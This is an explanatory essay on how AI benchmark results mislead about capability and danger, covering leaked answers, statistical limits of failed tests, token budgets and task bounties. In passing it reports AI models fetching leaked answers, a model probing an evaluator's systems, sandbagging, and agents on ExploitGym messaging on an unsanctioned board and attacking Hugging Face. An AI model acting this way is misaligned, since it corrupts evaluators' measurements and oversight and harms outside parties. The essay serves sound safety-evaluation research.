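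A model that finds a leaked answer can sometimes answer correctly without it. Anthropic identified 11 more cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 reached answers in unintended ways on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the model still got eight right, and its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking every leaked answer wrong will therefore tend to lower scores too much.

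Agents can also look up solutions to tests of dangerous skills. NIST, the US standards agency, found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a task in the cybersecurity test Cybench by downloading published walkthroughs and searching them for the secret text that proves success. It found one such case for o3.

### The bug fixes in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks in which a model fixes bugs in public software projects. The original fixes and the discussions around them are online, so models can learn them in training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the test.

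OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies for up to 15 turns per task, trying to get them to reveal what they remembered. All three reproduced original fixes or exact details of task descriptions for some tasks. GPT-5 had the answers and could have leaked them, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks. Some fixes are also short enough to guess. The evidence from Gemini 3 Flash is more convincing because, given only a task's identification number, it produced details of the description and the fix, including line numbers.

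GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the information provided. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the task description did not mention. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced this setting. If memorization explained all 31 successes, it would have added 6.2 points to the model's score. By comparison, the best published score had risen by 6.0 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%.

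Contamination helps a model most when the test is faulty. If a coding task's tests accept only the original fix, a model that remembers that fix passes, while a programmer who correctly fixes the bug another way fails. Similarly, where HLE's answer key is wrong, a model that had memorised the key could outscore one that worked out the correct answers.

OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of contamination in SWE-bench Pro and recommended it as a replacement. But OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise*, estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken.

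### A bias that more tasks do not remove

Suppose a model would get a share $p$ of the items right without any leaks. A share $\ell$ of the items has leaked to it, and the leak lets it answer a share $r$ of the leaked items it would otherwise have missed. If the leaked items are of typical difficulty, its score rises by

$$b=\ell r(1-p)$$

With $\ell$ = 0.2 and $r$ = 0.5, a model that would have scored 60% gains 4 points. It gains 1 point on an easy test where it would have scored 90%, and 9 points on a hard test where it would have scored 10%. Difficulty filters therefore make a test more vulnerable to leaks, because they leave more questions that a model could answer only with the help of a leak.

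The bias also differs between models. Suppose leaks raise model A's score from 60% to 64%, while model B, which has seen none of the tasks, scores 62%. A then leads by 2 points when it should trail by 2. As with incomplete coverage, adding more tasks that have leaked to the same extent only makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

Adding tasks does average out the part of the leak's effect that varies randomly from task to task, which a generalizability study would count as interaction variance. But the study would treat A's average gain of 4 points from the leak as part of A's universe score, so the generalizability coefficient could not reveal the inflation.

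Contamination can also distort curves of performance against model size. Larger models tend to memorise more of their training data, so a sudden rise on one task could mean that the largest model had memorised the answers.

### What the remedies cost

Keeping questions private blocks most of these routes, and comparing scores on public and private questions can reveal memorisation. But a small private set makes that comparison imprecise. If a model scores about 50% on 2,500 public questions and 500 private ones, the margin of error on the gap is about ±4.8 points, too wide to reliably detect that memorisation has raised the public score by 4 points. Private tests can also saturate, as Akhtar and colleagues note.

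The greater drawback of a private test is that outsiders cannot check its answers and have to trust the organisers' own checks. FutureHouse and Alibaba's researchers could find HLE's faulty answers because the questions were public. The questions in a private test may not stay private either, since evaluators normally have to send them to a developer's servers to test a commercial model. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a "double-blind" system that uses secure computing to hide the questions from the developer and the model's parameters from the evaluator, but it does not help outsiders check whether the answers are right.

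Organisers can instead keep replacing the questions. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) does this because models increasingly answer older search tests from memory. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* reports that the model MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of BrowseComp's tasks without web access. Some of those answers may have come from ordinary knowledge rather than leaks, but either way the test no longer measures only searching. New questions cost money to write and check, and they make scores from different dates harder to compare.

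For some tasks, such as BIG-bench's object counting, a program can easily generate new items, and anyone can inspect the program. But Zhang and colleagues object that such programs cover only a tiny part of the possible problems and usually just change the numbers. A developer could also train a model on millions of items from the same program. Other tasks need items that a simple program can't write, such as expert questions about Palmyrene inscriptions.

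When agents can search the web, evaluators can block sites known to contain the questions or limit agents to a fixed collection of pages. Blocking a site also removes its legitimate information, and searching a fixed collection is less realistic. Publishing the agents' search logs, as Han and colleagues did, at least lets others look for leaks the evaluators missed.

Delayed release is a compromise between secrecy and scrutiny. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private but promised to publish it by June 2025, or earlier if three independently developed open models reached 95%. A crowdsourced battery could do this in stages, publishing a random fifth of its private items each year and replacing them with new ones. Outsiders could check the published items for errors, and the organisers could use the remaining private ones to link scores from one year to the next.

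## What the results say about dangerous abilities

Leaked answers make a model look more capable than it is. When an ability is dangerous, underestimating the model can do more harm, because people may take a low score as reassurance and only later discover that the model has the ability.

Success on a task is stronger evidence that a model has an ability than failure is that it lacks one. Failure is good evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability only if the tasks cover that ability, the testers brought out the model's best performance, and the model did not deliberately underperform.

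### Checking a success

A single right answer to a four-option question is almost no evidence of ability, because a guess is right a quarter of the time. A model is very unlikely to guess a long secret string stored on a server, but it may obtain the string by cheating. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses an automated monitor to look for cheating. A configuration error had made one of its cyber tests impossible to solve, and a model taking the test ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. A pass gained this way would have been no evidence of the skill the test was meant to measure, but it would have revealed another skill that AISI might have found more worrying.

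One success also doesn't show how often the model succeeds. A model that succeeds in 2% of attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success in 149 independent tries. That success rate is enough for an attacker who can keep trying and tell when an attempt has worked, but not for someone who gets only one chance.

### How little 200 failures rule out

The $3/n$ rule for perfect scores also applies when a model fails every trial. If a model fails all 200 random trials, its true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. That is close enough to zero for a harmless skill, but may not be for a dangerous one.

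But contributed tasks are not random trials. If the 200 tasks are related enough to count as only 105 independent ones, as in the earlier example, the limit rises to nearly 3%. And if the contributors never wrote a task on the dangerous skill, the 200 failures put no limit on the success rate for that skill.

The limit also applies to an average over tasks. A model could succeed every time at one kind of attack, which is all an attacker needs, and still stay below 1.5% overall if that kind made up a small enough part of the universe of tasks.

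Rare behaviour raises a similar problem. If a model gives dangerous help in response to 1 in 10,000 queries, a test with 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of missing it. In ten million queries, we should expect about 1,000 dangerous responses. Testers would need about 30,000 queries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

### Forecasting behaviour that a test is too small to show

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, got more information out of a small test by measuring each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's response to that query shows the behaviour. They used this measure instead of recording whether the behaviour appeared on one attempt. A query that has never produced the behaviour may still have a one-in-a-million chance of doing so.

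Most of the risk often comes from a few unusually effective queries. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only the top 1 in $n$ queries reach. Jones and colleagues found that it tends to follow

$$-\log Q(n)=C\,n^{-\beta}$$

where $C$ and $\beta$ are positive constants, which they estimate from the ten riskiest queries in the test. Suppose the top 1 in 100 queries have a probability of at least $10^{-8}$, and the top 1 in 1,000 have at least $10^{-4}$. The exponent has halved, and under this formula it halves again with every tenfold increase. The forecast is therefore 1% for the top 1 in 10,000 and 10% for the top 1 in 100,000. A tester who ran each of the original 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen nothing.

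To check the method, the researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and used small samples to predict the risk of the riskiest query in much larger ones. When they used 900 queries to make predictions for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes and models, 72% were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by a factor of more than a thousand on average. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, while a simpler statistical model underestimated it in 72%.

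For most of these tests, Jones and colleagues computed the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute but ignores other responses that would give the same help. They also ran a smaller test that counted any response containing a key term. In 75% of cases in that test, the method correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time.

The forecasts assume that queries in the test and after release come from the same distribution. This assumption fails when attackers adapt their queries to the model, and it fails for a crowdsourced battery because the contributors were not trying to imitate attackers. Organisers could still borrow the idea of running each hazardous task hundreds of times, because a task that a model solves once in 500 attempts will almost always look impossible in a single run.

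### Failures that come from a small budget

Most tests limit how many tokens a model can use. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) raised these limits to 10 to 1,000 times the usual level. It tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, including 100 HLE questions, and added existing AISI data from two cyber tests. When a model's working grew too long to process at once, the model could replace the earlier part with a summary. It could also submit up to 999 answers.

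AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that when models were allowed 5 million tokens on HLE, scores kept rising well beyond the limit of about 64,000 that published tests typically set. In AISI's suite of short cyber tasks, models solved about 8% of the tasks only with a budget of 10 million tokens or more. No model completed The Last Ones, a longer exercise that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, with less than 30 million, so a cap of 5 million would have made every model look incapable of it.

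A test with a low token budget misses some of what an agent can do, starting with the longest tasks. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for a one-hour task. It also estimated that, with 2.5 million tokens, a leading model could succeed at least 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take a person up to about 2 hours, and that 50 million tokens raised this limit to about 14 hours.

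The token budget also affects how fast dangerous abilities seem to grow, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the previous year, estimated cyber ability grew about 60% faster with the larger budget.

Some of the gains depend on feedback. In one version of the experiment, the testers told the model whether each submission was right, so it could keep trying until it succeeded. This is fairly realistic for hacking, where an attacker can usually see whether an intrusion worked. It is less realistic for biology, where someone may wait weeks for the result of an experiment and not know which step went wrong. More compute also did not help on HealthBench, a test of medical advice, where every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

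Testers can also improve a model's tools and instructions. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* notes that a pass rate alone does not show whether more engineering would let a model solve more tasks. Transcripts, the full logs of what an agent did, help distinguish a model that had no idea how to proceed from one that was stopped by a missing program. A negative result also becomes weaker evidence over time, since people keep building better tools for models already in use.

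### Failures that the model chose

Many models refuse dangerous requests. A refusal counts as a failure on a hazard test, but it is evidence about the model's safeguards, not its knowledge. To measure that knowledge, developers can test a version of the model without the refusal training.

A model could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If it can tell when it is being tested, it could do this only during tests. In December 2025, AISI tested ten methods of detecting sandbagging, and *AI Safety at the Frontier* notes that some kinds of further training failed to bring out the hidden ability.

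### Why open calls collect few hazardous tasks

Public batteries such as HLE leave out weapons topics because a good task on making a weapon, with a worked solution, is a partial guide to making one. Whoever writes such a task can't publish it, discuss it with colleagues or get much academic credit for it. AISI does not publish the full scope of its methods because its work is sensitive.

Expertise is also scarce. An open call can reach the few scholars who read Palmyrene inscriptions, and they are free to write about them, but people who know how weapons programmes work are often legally barred from writing about what they know.

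Some answers are also hard to check. A program can confirm that an agent captured a secret string, but someone has to run a protocol in a laboratory to confirm that it works, and nobody should run the most dangerous ones. Testers therefore use safer stand-ins, such as a harmless procedure with similar steps or a skill that the dangerous project would require.

Failure on a stand-in task can be more informative than success, which is the reverse of the usual case. If a project requires a certain skill, a model that truly lacks it can't carry out the project on its own, so failure on a well-conducted test of that skill is reassuring. Success shows only that the model has one of the skills it needs. But the reassurance depends on the skill being indispensable, and an attacker may find a way around it or supply it themselves.

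### What METR and AISI paid for

Two organisations tried to fill the gap by paying outsiders for private tasks. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, wanted tasks such as finding security weaknesses in a network or having an agent copy itself onto a new server. Contributors had to keep their tasks off the public web, store them in private files, and turn off chat history if they used ChatGPT. AISI's *Opening our dangerous capabilities evaluation and agent scaffoldings bounty* asked for tests of whether a model could work independently in ways that might be risky, and tests of the foundational skills such work requires.

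| | METR | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | $300 per hour a professional would need for the task | £100–200 per hour spent developing the task |
| Typical award | $3,000 for a ten-hour task | £3,000–15,000 |
| Subjects | Several areas of risk | Autonomous systems only |
| Closed to new proposals | November 2024 | December 2024 |

METR paid out more than $100,000, enough for about 33 ten-hour tasks at its standard rate. AISI extended its deadline because interest exceeded its expectations, and it gave applicants who reached the second stage £2,000 for computing costs. AISI does not appear to have published how many tasks it bought. Neither scheme appears to have supplied many chemical or biological tests. AISI turned to experts for those subjects, and its 2024 tests used more than 600 private questions they had written, according to Data Phoenix's *AISI finds leading LLMs are still vulnerable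 to jailbreaking*.

METR paid contributors more for longer tasks, which also rewarded them for making tasks look long. In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, someone who sold METR a task for HCAST, its suite of agent tasks, describes having to recruit a tester for it. Both earned more if the tester reported more hours. The contributor says that they were honest, but METR's data listed the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. This seems to have done little damage, since the trend hardly changed when the contributor repeated METR's analysis using only tasks with properly measured times.

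One of METR's researchers replied that the team had made about as few tasks as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable, because good tasks are so expensive. Just measuring how long people took had cost over $150,000. The contributor had counted only 32 of the paper's 170 tasks as fully private, and using only those would make the error bars about 2.3 times as wide because the sample would be smaller.

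METR then moved away from the open bounty, and its *Pausing the Bounty* invited people to send ideas or build tasks under contract instead. By early 2026, models had nearly saturated even an expanded version of METR's task suite, according to its *February 2026 progress report*. This is a particular problem for a hazard test, because once a model passes almost everything, the test can no longer put an upper limit on the model's abilities.

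### Adding experts, trials and other evidence

Because tasks leave many gaps, assessors combine task results with other evidence. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes risk assessments that draw on capability tests, real-world impacts, extrapolation and information requested from the companies. METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max this way before its release.

Expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get harmful results out of a model, fills some gaps that fixed tasks leave. An expert can notice a promising but flawed answer and ask a better question. But another expert would have asked different questions, so it is hard to compare models or repeat the test.

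Crowds can also do red-teaming. In a month-long public challenge that Gray Swan (2025) ran with AISI, participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to carry out 44 harmful behaviours, and about 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. A developer who tried each behaviour once on one model, with a 3.4% chance of success each time, would have had a 21% chance of eliciting none of them. The percentage doesn't predict how often real attacks would succeed, because prizes attracted skilled people who learned from earlier attempts.

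Human trials come closer to measuring the danger itself. Researchers compare people who attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous project with the model's help to people who attempt it with only ordinary resources, such as the internet. This can show that a model with impressive test scores adds little to a web search, or that one with mediocre scores is very good at helping people learn. But large trials are expensive and small ones are imprecise. If 5 of 20 people succeed without the model and 10 of 20 succeed with it, the difference is 25 percentage points with a margin of error of about ±29, so the trial can't rule out that the model had no effect, even though the observed success rate doubled.

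Assessors shouldn't average task results with expert findings. If an expert gets a model to produce a working attack, that is evidence of a dangerous ability even if the model failed 200 tasks. The mismatch suggests that the expert found something the tasks missed.

### General ability as a warning sign

A broad battery with no weapons questions may still contain indirect evidence about weapons knowledge. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, compared models' scores on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a test of hazardous knowledge, with a general capability score based on 12 ordinary benchmarks, including BIG-Bench Hard. They used 26 chat models for their main analysis. The rank correlation was 0.875 for biology, 0.811 for chemistry and 0.860 for cybersecurity. (The published figures are negative because the researchers count hazardous knowledge as less safe.)

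With correlations that high and roughly normally distributed scores, the model with more general ability also has more hazardous knowledge in 81% to 85% of random pairs. Ranking models by general ability therefore helps decide which to examine first, but it gets about one pair in six wrong.

The models also ranged from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to the much larger Mixtral 8x22B. As with reliability, the correlation would be lower among models of similar ability. If general ability varied a fifth as much and nothing else changed, a correlation of 0.87 would fall to about 0.33, and choosing the model with more general ability would be right in only about 61% of pairs.

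The choice of training data can also break the link between general ability and hazardous knowledge. If a developer removes hazardous material from the training data, its model may do well on everything else and badly on WMDP. A modest model trained on virology papers could show the reverse pattern, and its low general score would be falsely reassuring. In more recent results from AISI, newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. Not all of those tasks are hazardous, but the results show that general progress doesn't improve every skill.

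WMDP measures knowledge, and someone can know how a procedure works without being able to carry it out. Even a score that correlated perfectly with WMDP would therefore be an incomplete measure of danger. In *METR Updates & Research Directions*, METR's founder, Barnes (2024), wants a test on which a higher number means more danger and a particular value indicates when safeguards are needed. A correlation can help with the first requirement but not the second. A rise in a general score is a good reason to examine a model more closely, but a low score is a poor reason to skip that examination.

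### How an average hides one hazardous skill

Suppose one of 200 tasks tests whether a model can take control of an industrial system. A new model's score on it jumps from 5% to 85%, and its other scores stay the same. The overall average rises by 0.4 points, far less than the margin of error on most batteries. If the model also gets slightly worse at many other tasks, such as sarcasm and chess, the average may fall.

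Averages can mislead in the other direction too. A dangerous project usually has several steps, and all of them have to work. If a project has ten steps and a model completes nine perfectly but always fails the tenth, the model's average is 90% and its chance of finishing the project is zero. If a later model or a human accomplice completes that step, the chance could go from zero to near certainty while the average rises by only ten points.

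Organisers who include hazardous tasks should therefore report those results separately and decide in advance which results would call for action. A combined safety score would not be an adequate substitute even if it were reliable, and Gringras found reason to doubt that such scores are. Gringras also considers it an open question whether evaluators can reliably assess catastrophic risks from agents, since measurements of even familiar properties such as social bias depend so heavily on the test's format.

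### Conduct that no task asked for

Some dangerous behaviour is unrelated to how well a model performs its tasks. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which they had to exploit known weaknesses in software, and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have acted mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. Many had tasks that had accidentally been made impossible.

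No task required any of this, and a table of tasks solved would not have shown it. METR pieced it together from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. The agents also together reached some goals that none of them could have reached alone, so testing one agent at a time would have understated what the group could do.

In a smaller incident the same month, AISI ran one cyber challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. If every run had the same 8% chance of this, a test with 20 runs would have had an 18% chance of missing the behaviour. Evaluators who save only the final scores would miss it however many runs they made.

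### The case for a public battery

Defenders of crowdsourced tests can accept all of this and still argue that the tests are useful for safety. Hundreds of contributors may think of dangers that a small team hasn't thought to look for. Since one good example is enough to show that a danger exists, a crowd doesn't have to be representative to find it.

*Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) offered a crowd rewards for clear, reproducible cases of AI agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals. It received 295 submissions and accepted nine (3%). So few cases would be little help in estimating how often agents misbehave, but they are valuable as proof that agents sometimes do. Anyone can examine them because the researchers published the submissions.

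Openness also matters for ordinary capability tests. When governments and companies rely on private tests, the public has to trust both the questions and the people who interpret the results, because outsiders can't check them. A public battery gives outsiders at least some independent evidence of how quickly models are improving.

The battery can also give early warning of dangerous abilities, because it costs less to run than a human trial or weeks of expert red-teaming. A developer could run it on every intermediate version of a model and start the expensive tests when the score passes a set level. That level should be low enough to allow for the battery's margin of error. This approach will miss some cases, since a dangerous skill can appear suddenly or with little change in the average score, so the developer should also run the expensive tests at fixed intervals.
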